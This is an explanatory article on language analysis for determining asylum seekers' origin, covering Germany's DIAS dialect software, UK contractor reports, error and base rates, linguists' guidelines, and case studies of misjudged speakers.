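# When AI Systems Judge Authenticity by How Someone Is Expected to Speak

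## What does it mean to judge authenticity by accent?

Some institutions check a person's claimed origin or identity by comparing their speech with the speech expected of someone with that origin or identity. They treat a poor fit as a reason to doubt the claim. A linguist, an official or a computer program may make the comparison. In asylum procedures, officials call this language analysis for the determination of origin (LADO), or origin analysis for short. European countries began to adopt it in the mid-1990s, according to the *Study on Language Assessment for Determination of Origin* (2022), a survey for the European Union Agency for Asylum (EUAA). Since 2017, Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees (BAMF) has used software called DIAS to do a first analysis.

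In an invented case, a 24-year-old man without a passport applies for asylum in Germany and truthfully says he is from Syria. An official asks him to describe a picture in his mother tongue over a telephone, and he talks for a little over two minutes. A result then appears on the official's screen: 70% Iraqi Arabic, 25% Levantine, 5% Gulf. The official had expected Levantine, the Arabic of Damascus and Beirut. But the man grew up in the far east of Syria, near the Iraqi border, where people's Arabic has much in common with Iraqi Arabic. The result describes his speech fairly, but he now has to explain why he sounds Iraqi.

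The man and his percentages are fictional, but the procedure is real. Juliane Beck describes it in *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), an article on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog.

### From a claim to a suspicion

Accent and dialect overlap in everyday use. An accent is a way of pronouncing a language: many people in eastern Tennessee say "right" with one long vowel, so it sounds close to "raht". A dialect is a regional or social variety with its own words, grammar and pronunciation. For example, the University of Sheffield's *Dialectology* notes that a bread roll is a "bread-cake" in Yorkshire and an "oggie" in Cornwall. Dialect also comes in degrees. *Automatic Dialect Density Estimation for African American English* (2022) describes one common measure, the number of non-standard features in an utterance divided by the number of words, so six such features in forty words give a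 density of 0.15. "Judging by accent" is loose shorthand for tests that may consider dialect as well as accent. DIAS, for example, analyses sentence structure as well as sound.

The process that leads to suspecting the man of fraud has five steps. He says he is from Syria. An official or a program uses that claim to determine how he would be expected to speak. His speech is recorded and analyzed to measure how he does speak. The measured speech is compared with the expected speech, and they don't match. Finally, someone infers that his claim is false and perhaps that he is lying. Any of these steps can go wrong even when the other four are sound.

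The claim is the step that people notice least. "I am Syrian" is a statement about nationality, which is a legal status, whereas a person's speech reflects where they learned to live among others. Nineteen linguists drew this distinction in the Language and National Origin Group's *Guidelines for the Use of Language Analysis* (2004), which say that language analysis can sometimes support a conclusion about a person's country of socialisation but cannot reliably determine nationality. Refugee law requires nationality, and Manzotti points out in *A European language detection software to determine asylum seekers’ country of origin* that asylum decisions generally use the linguistic result to settle it anyway. A woman with Syrian parents and Syrian citizenship who grew up in Kuwait would be telling the truth if she said she was Syrian, even though she spoke Gulf Arabic. Improving the later steps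 would not help her, because the test is evidence of where she grew up and the official needs to establish her citizenship.

The expected speech comes from an expectation model, a description of how people from a given place or group speak. The model may be statistical, like the Levantine Arabic figures that DIAS compares recordings with, or it may be an expert's own knowledge. It fails when it describes the wrong people. Much of the published work on Arabic dialects is based on elderly and rural speakers, according to the University of Manchester's *Language analysis in asylum applications*, while many applicants are young and mix in urban forms. Vallorani (2026) adds in *When Your Voice Becomes Evidence* that BAMF has not disclosed where most of its speech databases come from, so outsiders cannot check whether they cover remote areas and minorities. In the invented case, the official makes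 a cruder mistake by equating Syria with Levantine Arabic, which does not match how people speak in the far east of the country.

Even a perfect model can misjudge a speaker if the recording misrepresents how they speak. In its staff tutorial, *Sprach- und Dialekterkennung DIAS Release 3.1* (2022), BAMF asks for at least two minutes of speech through a telephone handset. The program then checks how much speech the recording contains and how far the voice stands out from the noise, and staff should repeat a recording that falls short. These checks can catch a bad line, but not a speaker who slips into the formal Arabic of school and television, which the University of Manchester page explains is natural in an interview with a stranger. People also drift towards an interpreter's dialect, sometimes without noticing. The analysis can add further errors. *Can LLM Agents Identify Spoken Dialects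 like a Linguist?* describes a 2026 experiment on Swiss German in which a program first transcribed the speech sounds. The program's reported error rate on languages outside its training was 33.3%.

The comparison comes next and turns a matter of degree into something close to a yes or no. DIAS divides its percentages among five kinds of Arabic (Maghrebi, Egyptian, Levantine, Iraqi and Gulf), Dari and Persian. These percentages only rank the listed options. They do not show whether an unlisted dialect would have fitted better, and "70% Iraqi" does not mean a 70% chance that the man comes from Iraq. Someone still has to decide how much Levantine would have been enough. The Home Office's *Language analysis* (2025), its guidance for UK asylum staff, describes a procedure that relies on human analysts instead. The final report places the speaker on a five-point scale from "highly likely aligns"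 with the claimed community to "highly unlikely aligns", with a middle point for cases the analyst can neither confirm nor refute. The scale needs this point because language cannot always distinguish between two countries. Ethnic Hazaras, for example, speak the same variety in Afghanistan and Pakistan.

A mismatch flag marks a person's speech as not fitting what they have said about themselves, such as "highly unlikely aligns" for someone who claims to come from Damascus. The flag does not establish fraud, because the person may have parents from another city, or may have spent years in a third country or months travelling with people who spoke differently. According to the University of Manchester page, the Home Office or its contractors sometimes mistake this ordinary blending of ways of speaking for deliberate distortion.

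On paper, both governments stop short of this inference. The Home Office forbids decisions based on the language report alone, and Manzotti records the German government's statement that DIAS results "can neither confirm nor refute" what applicants say about their origin. Yet a BAMF staff instruction, the *Dienstanweisung Asylverfahren*, presents the same analysis as support for verifying or falsifying the country of origin. The result also affects the case well before any decision, because BAMF runs the test at registration and the interviewing officer uses it to prepare questions. The interview with the man from the border will therefore be planned around Iraq.

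### Counting the errors

Three numbers describe how such a test performs. The false positive rate is the share of truthful people it flags. If 900 applicants tell the truth and the test flags 90 of them, the rate is 10%. The hit rate is the share of false claims it flags. If another 100 applicants make false claims and the test flags 80 of them, the rate is 80%. The base rate is the share of all tested people whose claims are false, which is 10% for these 1,000 applicants.

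The base rate, meaning the share of people in the group who are lying, affects how likely a flag is to be correct. In this made-up group the test produces 170 flags, and 90 of them, more than half, fall on truthful people. If the same test is given to 1,000 applicants of whom 500 are lying, it flags 400 liars and 50 truthful people, so about one flag in nine is wrong, even though the test is no better.

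Who gets tested therefore matters a great deal, and the two countries choose differently. Germany uses DIAS as a standard step when an applicant whose language it covers has no valid passport or comparable document. Britain allows a test only when an officer has specific reasons to suspect a false claim and a senior caseworker authorises it. The British rule should raise the base rate of false claims among those tested, but one of the Home Office's listed reasons for suspicion is a dialect or accent "inconsistent" with the claimed origin. Officers who follow the list will send truthful people with unusual speech to the analyst more often than other truthful people, and the analyst is most likely to wrongly flag these same people. The suspicion and the test result then rest partly on the same evidence, so an official who treats them as two separate signs counts that evidence twice.

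All three numbers differ from accuracy in naming dialects. An agency may report how often its software identifies the right dialect, which is worth knowing, but the software can label a dialect reasonably and still flag the speaker wrongly, as it did with the man from eastern Syria. It can also label a dialect correctly and miss a false claim. An Iraqi who grew up in Damascus and falsely claims Syrian citizenship would be correctly labeled Levantine and not flagged.

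### Four tasks that people confuse

Computers do several things with voices, and only some of them involve an idea of how a person ought to sound.

| Task | Question | Yardstick | Role of expected speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a dialect | Which variety is this? | Models of several dialects | The whole answer depends on it |
| Recognising an individual voice (speaker verification) | Is this the same person as before? | That person's own stored recording | No expectation about a group in the comparison itself |
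| Transcribing words | What did the speaker say? | Usual pronunciations of words | Needed to find the words; gives no verdict on the speaker |
| Detecting synthetic speech | Did a human being produce this? | Examples of real and generated voices | Indirect: a notion of what real speech sounds like |

Accounts of DIAS have mixed up the first two tasks from the start. In 2017 International Business Times described its technology as the same that banks and insurers use to verify people over the phone, as did Biometric Update's *Germany to use voice recognition software to analyze refugees’ dialects*. BAMF itself classifies the procedure as *Sprachbiometrie* (speech biometrics) in its instruction. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research and advocacy group, asked in *The BAMF’s controversial dialect recognition software* which of the two tasks the tool was meant to perform.

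Dialect recognition and bank voice checks share some technology. DIAS uses i-vectors, compact numerical summaries of how a stretch of speech sounds, which engineers first developed to recognise speakers. But a bank compares a voice with a recording the customer made when enrolling, while the asylum office has no earlier recording of the applicant and compares his speech with that of strangers. A low error rate for bank checks is therefore no reason to trust a dialect label.

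Transcription is only meant to produce text, but it also depends on expected pronunciation. The Linguistic Society of America's *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) summarises a study by Lai, van Hell and Lipski that compared people from eastern Tennessee and central Pennsylvania reading aloud. The recogniser identified fewer vowels correctly for the Tennessee speakers, and half of its errors on their speech came from a regional vowel shift. In an interview, a transcript with such errors could make a consistent account look inconsistent. Even when speakers described adjusting or suppressing their accent, the recogniser still made errors that came largely from the shift, perhaps because people mostly don't control such vowels consciously. That is also an argument for origin analysis, because features that people cannot easily suppress may be hard for an impostor to imitate.

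A fake-voice detector, the tool for the fourth task, doesn't test a claim about where the speaker is from. But its designers have to train it on examples of genuine speech, and if few of the speakers in those examples have a certain accent, it might rate a real person with that accent as less genuine than other real people.

### Where institutions use such judgments, and why

Asylum offices have the clearest reason to judge origin by speech, because many applicants have no documents and some lie. Some applicants lost their papers while fleeing, and others were never issued any. The EUAA study found that 8 of the 31 European countries it covered used origin analysis. Three others had given it up, mainly because of the cost, and six were considering it. Countries that had introduced it mostly cited rising numbers of applications, or more applications without documents or with fraudulent claims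 of origin. Germany turned to software after the arrivals of 2015 and 2016 and a scandal over Franco A., a German far-right extremist who had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian. Even the nineteen linguists who urged caution acknowledged that undocumented claims are difficult for governments.

A test can also help the applicant. In Sweden, applicants may request an analysis to support their case. In the UK, the Home Office guidance *Language analysis* (UK Visas and Immigration, 2026) requires officers to grant protection when the report strongly supports the claimed nationality and the applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution in that country. For a truthful applicant without papers, two or twenty minutes of ordinary talk may be the best evidence available.

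Some banks check a caller's voice because someone who has stolen a customer's details can answer the security questions. Voice cloning, which can imitate a particular person from a recording, weakens that check and creates demand for fake-voice detectors. Accent may also matter in remote hiring, where an interviewer who knows a candidate only from a video call could take an accent that does not seem to fit the CV as a sign of an impostor. There is little evidence that employers do this systematically.

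## Does the way people speak show where they come from?

Origin analysis assumes that growing up in a place leaves lasting traces in a person's speech. In the early 1990s the Swedish immigration service built a test on this assumption. Spotti and Detailleur (2011), in *Placing Shibboleths at the Institutional Gate*, write that a growing number of western countries then adopted the test, which had partly become a private business by 1997. Their title alludes to a biblical story in which guards at a river crossing identified fleeing enemies by how they pronounced "shibboleth".

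The Dutch immigration service, which opened its own language bureau in 2000, reasoned that someone who claims to have spent a substantial part of their life in an area should speak at least one of the languages or varieties widely used there. In 2008 the service acknowledged that nobody had examined this assumption sufficiently, but it thought common sense could settle the matter.

The modest version of the idea that speech shows origin is that people who grow up in a place usually pick up its speech and keep recognisable traces of it. The strict version is that everyone from the place does, so a person without those traces must come from somewhere else. Linguists at the University of Manchester say that governments assume something like the strict version, in which speech "invariably" reflects origin. The modest version is enough to support a truthful applicant whose speech matches their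 claimed origin, but rejecting someone because of a mismatch requires something much closer to the strict one.

### Why speech is evidence

Few critics deny the modest version, and the nineteen linguists behind the 2004 guidelines accept it. Some of the best illustrations, including the Arabic and Kurdish examples below, come from another critic, the linguist Yaron Matras (2025), in *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO)*. He has examined about five hundred official reports, and his team wrote counter-analyses for refused applicants.

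| Kind of feature | Example | Where people use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | First consonant of the Arabic for "hungry" | "j" in Daraa, southern Syria; hard "g" in Cairo |
| Grammar | Arabic for "not" in phrases like "not hungry" | *mu* in Syria and Iraq; *mish* in Egypt, North Africa and the southern Levant |
| Vocabulary | Arabic for "tomato" | *banadora* in Syria; *tamatim* in Egypt |
| Loanwords | Arabic *hizb*, "political party", in a person's Kurdish | Suggests contact with Arabic, as in Syria |

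A single feature of someone's speech is rarely enough to show where they come from. Someone who says *mish* could be Egyptian, but could also be Palestinian. If the same person says a hard "g" where Palestinians say "j", they are much more likely to be from Egypt, because few other places combine the two features. Matras stresses that the combination provides the evidence. Hearing *mish* twenty times in a recording is no stronger evidence of Egyptian origin than hearing it once.

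The analyst also has to know which words to listen to. People in Daraa use a hard "g" in some words, such as the one for "minutes", where people in Cairo use a catch in the throat like the one in "uh-oh". An analyst who counted hard "g" sounds without noting which words they occur in could mistake a man from Daraa for an Egyptian.

Loanwords are useful where one dialect crosses a border, because the two sides may borrow from different official languages. D. Rietkerk proposed a procedure for using them in such cases in a 2005 conference paper. The paper is listed in the *LADO Bibliography*, a reading list from the Language and Asylum Research Group (LARG) at the University of Essex.

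Perhaps the best argument for the test is that regional speech is hard to imitate, and Matras describes the slips that give some impostors away. Some overuse a distinctively Syrian feature, putting *mu* before a verb where Syrians would say *ma*. Others produce forms that nobody uses, such as a Kurdish "fifteen" that literally meant "one and five", apparently a botched version of the "ten and five" that people say around Afrin in northern Syria. Several such slips are persuasive evidence against a speaker whose life story doesn't account for them. But Matras drew these examples from casework and doesn't report how often truthful speakers make similar slips.

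Working out where people come from by how they speak requires a good description of speech in each place. Matras's team had recordings of Arabic speakers from fifteen countries and Kurdish speakers from more than 120 locations. Where nobody has collected such material, the analyst has much less evidence to work with.

### Citizenship and borders

The linguists' most basic objection is that speech does not show citizenship, as with the Syrian woman who grew up in Kuwait. Matras gives the example of an applicant who says he lived in Syria as a small child, had an Egyptian mother and soon moved to Egypt. The British government's contractor, a Swedish firm called Verified, would test whether he is Syrian, although given his account he should sound Egyptian. If he does, his speech fits what he said, but a report that he does not sound Syrian still counts against him.

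Speech may not show which side of a border someone comes from. The guidelines point out that ethnic Armenians speak the same variety in Armenia and Azerbaijan, as Hazaras do in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Analysts' reference books may also describe differences between neighbouring countries that do not exist in speech. In one British case, Verified concluded that a speaker of Kurmanji, the northern variety of Kurdish, could not come from Syria because he said *xarin* for "food" instead of *xwarin*. The firm relied on a publication that linked the shorter form to northwestern Iraq and a neighbouring province of Turkey. Matras found that this observation came from the speech of one man from Turkey and that the publication had no data on that sound in Syria.

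Recordings in the Manchester database contained both forms on both sides of the border. In the official interview, Verified's interviewer, who had grown up in Syria, used both pronunciations in a single sentence. The firm had treated a feature that occurs in Iraq as if it did not also occur in Syria, a common error in expectation models.

### Speech that mixes, adapts and fades

The strict version also assumes that people speak the language that outsiders associate with their region. Spotti and Detailleur examined the case of a Sudanese man who said he belonged to the Ghulfan, one of the Nuba peoples, and had always lived in Dilling, a town in the Nuba Mountains. The Dutch analyst could not see how the man could have spent his life there without learning any of the local language. The analyst concluded "with utmost certainty" that the man did not come from the region and that he spoke the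 Arabic of the capital, Khartoum.

The man had told the interviewer that about 85% of people in Dilling spoke Arabic, and the analyst rejected his information about the town's languages as incorrect. But a survey published in 2006 found that about 89% of residents mainly used Arabic outside the home. Among the Ghulfan there, fewer than 12% of the older generation wanted their children to learn the tribal language, and only about 3% of people aged 20 to 39 did. Successive governments had promoted Arabic since independence in 1956. An organisation of Nuba exiles still backed the Dutch expectation. Spotti and Detailleur attribute its position to a political interest in presenting Nuba culture as strong and intact.

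The surveys show that an Arabic-speaking Ghulfan man from Dilling was ordinary, though they don't prove that this man came from there. His lack of a Nuba language was therefore almost no evidence against him. His Arabic also had features that did not match Khartoum Arabic, such as a "y" in the word for "mountain" where Khartoum speakers use a different consonant. These might have been traces of a local variety, but no linguist had yet described the Arabic of the Nuba Mountains.

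The interview probably changed how he spoke. The interpreter mostly addressed him in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, with an Egyptian accent. The man had taught Arabic in a secondary school for years, and when an official speaks formal Arabic to a teacher, the teacher will tend to answer in the most prestigious Arabic he knows. He would then have used less of the everyday speech that the analyst was supposed to assess.

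Matras reports a similar case involving a man from Daraa. Verified counted two of his pronunciations as typical of Cairo. One was a catch in the throat that is almost universal in Levantine cities, and the other was an "h" that Arabic speakers pronounce when they speak carefully. For the man's appeal, Matras's team recorded him saying more than a hundred phrases, and these matched a speaker from Daraa far more closely than one from Cairo.

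In the Daraa case, the firm had not cited any form from the first recording that belonged only to Egypt, so the man had no Egyptian speech to unlearn, even if he had time to practise before the second. Matras does list a change between two recordings as a possible sign of imitation, for instance when *tamatim* in the first becomes *banadora* in the second.

Years abroad can change speech more deeply. In a 2014 lecture summarised by the University of Oslo, the linguist Monika Schmid described people who were adopted from Korea by families in France when they were three to nine years old. As adults, they could not recognise even the simplest Korean words. Their case is extreme because they lost all contact with Korean. A child who flees with her parents may still hear her first language every day. The adoptees' case is most relevant to children who emigrate alone, who Schmid said nearly always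 lose their first language.

Adults keep more of their first language, but their speech changes too, and Schmid argued that even people who leave after puberty cannot conclusively prove their origin through language. She found that German Jews who emigrated soon after Hitler came to power tended to preserve their German better than those who left after the pogrom of November 1938, and suggested that trauma may have affected the later group's attachment to the language. If she is right, language tests of origin may be least reliable for some of the people who have suffered most. The comparison alone cannot establish that trauma was the cause, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

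### When the interview misses the first language

An analyst can only work with the language on the recording. According to the guidelines, Germany conducted some asylum interviews in English, often the applicant's second language. Such recordings miss much of the evidence about someone's home region, and limited English can make a truthful person sound incoherent. Changing the interview language may not be simple. In Sierra Leone, people move between English and Krio, an English-based creole, without a clear boundary, and the linguists note that speaking only one of them may be impossible.

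A badly worded instruction can do the same damage. Matras describes a seventeen-year-old from Qamishli in northern Syria who was speaking Kurmanji, the expected language, to Verified's interviewer. After about five minutes the interviewer told him to talk in his "mother tongue", which in Kurdish is literally "the language of your mother". The boy hesitated and explained that his mother came from Iraq and had spoken to him in Sorani, another Kurdish language. The interviewer said he could give no further guidance, so the boy continued in Sorani.

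The firm reported that the boy "could not speak Kurmanji during the interview" and that the result was inconsistent with his claim "with certainty", since Sorani is not native to Syria. The Home Office refused him asylum, but withdrew the decision after a counter-analyst produced a full transcript. The firm's analyst had correctly identified his Sorani, but the boy had explained in the recording why he spoke it, so anyone paying attention to what he said could have seen the mistake without linguistic skill.

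### What the linguists asked for in 2004

The Language and National Origin Group turned these objections into eleven guidelines. Under them, linguists should advise governments, which should weigh the language evidence alongside everything else they know before deciding. Qualified linguists with current knowledge of the language and its neighbours should do the analysis. Speaking a language does not by itself qualify someone to analyse it. Practitioners still dispute this last point, because many agencies rely on native speakers without training in linguistics.

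Analysts should state their certainty in words such as "likely" or "highly unlikely" and never as a percentage, because the linguists thought this kind of evidence could not support one. DIAS, which Germany introduced thirteen years later, displays percentages. Analysts should also be free to reject a recording that is too short or unclear, or one in which the interpreter did not speak the applicant's language. Ideally, they should collect the speech themselves, or at least advise on how to collect it.

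For dialects that cross a border, the linguists set out a procedure. The analyst must first identify any features that reliably separate the two sides, then draw them out without steering the speaker's answers. If no such features exist, or none turn up in the recording, the analyst must conclude that language cannot show which side the speaker comes from. This procedure would have helped the Kurdish speaker who said *xarin*, because the firm would have had to show beforehand that Syrians do not say it.

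According to the University of Essex's *Improving language analysis to create a fairer system for asylum seekers*, governments in Europe, North America and Australia have adopted guidelines that its linguist Peter Patrick helped develop, and companies routinely cite them. Companies don't always follow them fully, however. Matras notes that Verified words its certainty as the linguists asked but ties the words to a numerical scale, and that its reports mention in their general remarks that speakers adapt to their listeners but mostly ignore this in the analysis.

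### Joseph's languages

The anthropologist Jan Blommaert thought these failures had a common cause. Blommaert (2009), in *Language, asylum and the national order*, examined the case of Joseph Mutingira, an asylum seeker in Britain who said he was from Rwanda but spoke Kinyarwanda, its national language, poorly. A student's account of the article, CUNY's *Summary of “Language, Asylum and the National Order” by Jan Blommaert*, gives the life story behind this. Joseph grew up speaking English with his parents and siblings, and his father restricted the children's lives. After attackers killed his father and siblings, he went to live with an uncle and stopped attending school. He picked up some Kinyarwanda and some Runyankole, a language of neighbouring Uganda, from people around him and from books. He was imprisoned and abused before he escaped to Britain, where the Home Office rejected his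 claim, partly because he was not fully fluent in any of his languages.

British officials had a reason for expecting more Kinyarwanda. *Mugisha, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State* (National Archives), a High Court judgment in a different Rwandan case, quotes Foreign Office advice that someone who had lived in Rwanda was highly unlikely to be unable to speak it. That is sound as a statement about most Rwandans. The Foreign Office also advised officials to consider the person's knowledge of the country and general credibility.

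Blommaert argued that a person's repertoire, meaning all the languages and styles they can use, "reflects a life, not just birth". Joseph's had been formed by isolation, violence and flight, and his mixture of half-learned languages fitted that life. The officials pictured him as someone from one community with one language of its own. Blommaert called this approach "modernist reactions to postmodern realities", meaning that states sort people into national languages while war and migration produce more and more people who do not fit these categories. Eades (2009) singled out the phrase in *Comment on Jan Blommaert's 'Language, Asylum, and the National Order'*.

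Blommaert gave another example in *Application for asylum denied because of wrong language analysis*, an interview with his university's newspaper, Univers. Officials had rejected people from Sierra Leone for having French accents, because the country's official language is English. They did not know that many migrants from nearby French-speaking countries had moved to Sierra Leone before its civil war. Joseph's claim eventually succeeded, which Blommaert described as one of the few such successes.

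The Foreign Office advice and Blommaert's argument are compatible. If officials know nothing about a man except that he claims to be Rwandan, poor Kinyarwanda is strong evidence against him. Once he has said that his family spoke English and kept him apart from others, poor Kinyarwanda is roughly what they should expect if he is telling the truth. His speech is then much weaker evidence against him, because the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the speech is if his claim is true and if it is false, moves much closer to one. Officials would still need to find out whether the childhood he describes is real, which his Kinyarwanda alone cannot show.

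This is a problem for Blommaert's approach, because an impostor can invent a childhood too. The test would be useless if a life story could explain any way of speaking, but a specific story can be checked against how the person speaks. Joseph's story implies that he speaks fluent household English that stopped developing early, and Kinyarwanda that he learned late. A linguist could look for both.

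### Moving between places

In *Duly verified?*, Matras (2018) criticised how Verified, a firm the Home Office hired in 2015, framed its reports. Its analysts compared each applicant with two fixed possibilities. For an Arabic speaker who claimed to be Syrian, the alternative was always Egypt, and for a Kurdish speaker it was always Iraq. If a Syrian used the formal Arabic *sana* for "year" instead of the everyday Syrian *sine*, the analysts could count it as Egyptian, because Egyptians also say *sana*. The format did not allow for a Syrian speaking formally, or for someone who had grown up in two countries.

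Matras first asks whether the recording is compatible with the person's account of their life. If it is not, the analyst looks for the explanation that fits best. Each place where someone has lived may leave its own layer in their speech, which Matras calls "layered socialisation".

His clearest example is a young Kurd from a Syrian village two kilometres from the Iraqi border. The man's family fled to a camp in Iraq when he was eight, and he later worked there. Sprakab, another Swedish contractor, reported that he sounded like someone from northern Iraq and lacked the clear Arabic influence expected in a Syrian's speech. Matras's team found that he mixed features from both countries. He said "my mother" in a form more usual in Syria and "here" in a form that matched Iraq, alternated between the two countries' forms of "she said", and used several Arabic loanwords. This is about what one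 would expect of a Syrian boy who had grown up partly in Iraq, and a tribunal accepted this explanation.

Defenders of the contractors' approach think their critics expect too much of language. *Improving objectivity, balance and forensic fitness in LAAP*, by Hoskin, Cambier-Langeveld and Foulkes, replies directly to Matras. By Matras's account, they argue that an analyst should test the client's question rather than reconstruct a person's life. He reports that they call other languages and dialects "secondary influences" and say nobody can know how these affected a particular person, so the test should establish the main place of socialisation.

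They are right that analysts can seldom measure such influences separately. But the influences still affect the recorded speech, and an analyst who ignores them will attribute their effects to the wrong origin. When the main place is unclear, as it was for the boy who left at eight, "cannot tell" would be a more accurate answer than a choice between two countries. Matras's cases show how the method goes wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate how often, because they come from people who contested a refusal.

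### Which objections defeat the premise

The strict rule that everyone from a region speaks its traditional language is false. A town where most people have switched to Arabic is enough to refute it, and so is a life like Joseph's. Speech also cannot establish citizenship, however good the recording is.

Other objections rule out the test only for some people. Where people speak the same way on both sides of a border, language can point to the region but not the country. Children who left early and lost contact with their first language may show no usable trace of it in their speech. The speech of adults who have been away for years usually still provides evidence, but it is weaker, and the analyst must allow for the time abroad.

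The modest version of the claim still holds when people adapt their speech to the listener or are interviewed in the wrong language. These problems make the sample unreliable, but a better interview can often fix that, as the second recording of the man from Daraa suggests. Mixed speech limits the test in a different way, because the mixture can itself be evidence if it fits the places where the person says they have lived.

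As a result, an unexpected feature deserves more weight than a missing one. If a man from Aleppo lacks some local word, he may have dropped it, replaced it with a formal one or never used it. If he consistently uses the Egyptian "g" but reports no connection with Egypt or Egyptians, his pronunciation needs an explanation.

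## How well do human analysts judge a speaker's origin?

An analyst has to notice the Egyptian "g", decide how much it matters and say how sure they are. Germany uses software for the first check, but the EUAA study found that an expert does the full analysis in every European country with an origin-analysis procedure. Sprakab, for years the main supplier of these analyses to the British government, reportedly wrote about 40,000 reports in its first ten years, or roughly eleven a day. Kim Wilson's University of York thesis, *Language Analysis for the Determination of Origin (LADO): An Investigative Study* (2016), cites that figure and summarizes what researchers then knew about the accuracy of such reports, which was very little.

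### From recording to conclusion

Analysts work from a recording of 15 to 60 minutes. Contractors for the UK usually talk to the applicant remotely for about twenty minutes, while the Dutch immigration service (IND) holds a longer interview in person, with an interpreter. The interviewer asks about the applicant's home town, family, work, food and festivals, and avoids the reasons for fleeing. Matras objects that these questions often produce the name of a dish or a singer instead of whole sentences, so the analyst hears plenty of sounds but little grammar.

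Agencies differ in who analyses the recordings. At the IND, a native speaker of the language analyses the recording, a supervising linguist checks whether the examples support the conclusion, and both sign the report. To get the job, the native speaker must name verifiable differences between neighbouring varieties in test cases. Lingua, the Swiss government's unit, wants one person to do both jobs, an academically trained linguist with an active command of the language. Verified, which took over most of the British work, pairs native speakers, whom it calls analysts, with a linguist who writes the report. Its interviewer is almost always one of the analysts, whereas the IND keeps the interviewer and interpreter out of the analysis.

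A typical report lists features of sound, grammar and vocabulary, with examples from the recording, and places the result on a scale. Verified's British reports in the 2010s used a seven-point scale, from +3 (consistent "with certainty" with the claimed community) to −3 (inconsistent with certainty). The IND chose among phrases such as "definitely", "probably" and "definitely not". De Taalstudio, the firm that supplies most second opinions for refused applicants in the Netherlands, lets its experts word their conclusions freely.

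Agencies say they test recruits, spot-check reports and compare one analyst's results with another's. These checks show whether analysts agree, but measuring their accuracy requires knowing where the speakers really come from.

### Forty-two listeners and seven voices

Wilson ran such a test in 2009. Forty-two people heard seven short recordings of English, five by Ghanaians and two by Nigerians, and judged how likely it was that each speaker was using Ghanaian English. Some listeners were Ghanaians with no training in linguistics. The others were British linguistics students, academic phoneticians and working origin analysts, all of whom received a three-page description of Ghanaian pronunciation.

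The Ghanaians gave the right answer 86% of the time and the professional analysts 50%. With "unsure" answers excluded, the phoneticians reached 81% and the professionals 55%. The students, at 68%, also did better than the professionals. Because five of the seven voices were Ghanaian, a listener who accepted every speaker as Ghanaian would have scored 71%.

The professionals' result is weak evidence of their everyday error rate, because they did not know the variety, had no native speaker to consult and heard only short clips. At least one of them also commented on intonation, although the reference sheet covered vowels and consonants. The result does suggest that experience in origin analysis transfers poorly to an unfamiliar language. Some agencies' supervising linguists do not speak the languages they supervise, so they probably could not catch an analyst's mistake by ear.

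The Ghanaians chose the most confident answers far more often than the other groups did, but across the test, confident listeners were not significantly more accurate than hesitant ones. An analyst who reports an origin "with certainty" therefore needs other evidence that they are usually right when certain.

All four groups wrongly accepted Nigerians as Ghanaian more often than they wrongly rejected Ghanaians. In an asylum office, that tendency would let false claims through but spare truthful applicants. The study used only two Nigerian voices, however, so the result may reflect those two speakers. The groups also misjudged different recordings. For one voice, 44% of the Ghanaian listeners and 10% of the academics were wrong, and for another, 11% of the Ghanaian listeners and 40% of the academics were wrong. Wilson took this as a reason to have native speakers and linguists work together.

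### Eight cases with a known answer

After a 2007 amnesty in the Netherlands, some applicants whom the authorities had refused could give their true identities, even if these differed from their earlier claims. The Dutch immigration service (IND) could then compare 124 of its old language reports with the origins it now accepted as correct. Cambier-Langeveld (2010), in *The role of linguists and native speakers in language analysis*, examined eight of these cases in detail because a counter-expert, a linguist who reviews a report for the applicant, had also judged the speaker.

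| Cases | Claimed origin | Established origin | IND report | Counter-expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | South Sudan | Nigeria | Nigeria | Sudan plausible |
| 1 | Sierra Leone | Ghana | Not Sierra Leone | Not Sierra Leone |
| 2 | Sierra Leone | Nigeria | Nigeria (one "possibly") | Sierra Leone likely |
| 2 | Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Cannot tell |
| 1 | Azerbaijan | Armenia | Armenia | Azerbaijan, hardly any doubt |
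| 1 | Saudi Arabia | Jordan | "Definitely" Iraq | Saudi Arabia possible |

The IND correctly rejected the claimed origin in all eight cases. Only one counter-expert clearly agreed, and that person was the only one who was both a linguist and a native speaker. Five counter-experts gave some support to a false claim. The IND suggested a wrong alternative origin only once, when it said a Jordanian was from Iraq, and it used the strongest wording on its scale for that conclusion.

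These results reflect badly on the counter-experts, but they don't show how often the IND was wrong. In *LADO and the pressure to draw strong conclusions*, Maaike Verrips (2011) pointed out that all eight applicants had made false claims that the IND had caught. An analyst who rejected everyone would also have scored eight out of eight. The eight don't include any false claimants whom the IND believed, because those applicants had no reason to pay for a second opinion. The full set of 124 did include truthful applicants, but Wilson's account doesn't include an error rate for them. Verrips, who directed De Taalstudio, and Cambier-Langeveld, who wrote from the agency's side, both had a stake in the matter.

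The Armenian cases show the difficulty best. Two counter-experts said they could not tell whether the speakers came from Armenia or Azerbaijan, in line with the 2004 guidelines' warning about this border. The IND named Armenia in all three cases and was right. Its analysts may have heard a difference that the linguists missed. But an analyst who assigned every such speaker to Armenia would also have been right three times, and would have misjudged Armenians from Azerbaijan. Only cases where the applicant truly came from Azerbaijan could show which explanation is correct.

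The two sides also argued over the counter-experts' qualifications. Helen Fraser (2011), in a response to Cambier-Langeveld's article, said that they did not meet the guidelines' requirements. One was described only as a professor of Armenian studies. Cambier-Langeveld answered in *Clarification of the issues in language analysis* (2012) that all of them had trained in linguistics, and that one, who wrote two of the eight counter-reports, had played a key role in drafting the guidelines. This exchange does not undermine her more cautious conclusion from 2010 that agencies have to test analysts' ability because nobody can infer it from degrees, mother tongue or confidence.

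Wilson proposed a larger study to five agencies, but it never took place for lack of cooperation. When Matras reviewed the dispute over native speakers in 2025, the experiment he discussed was still the one with the Ghanaian voices.

### Who wrote the reports on Syrians

The Home Office moved most of its language analysis work from Sprakab to Verified after criticism that included a 2014 Supreme Court ruling. For his 2018 article, Matras obtained fifty Verified reports from applicants' lawyers, 25 on Arabic and 25 on Kurmanji. All the applicants said they were Syrian, received unfavourable reports and appealed. Of the nine appeals whose outcome he knew, eight succeeded. The sample is small, since the Home Office ordered 4,760 reports from the two firms between 2014 and 2017, and unrepresentative, since it includes only contested refusals.

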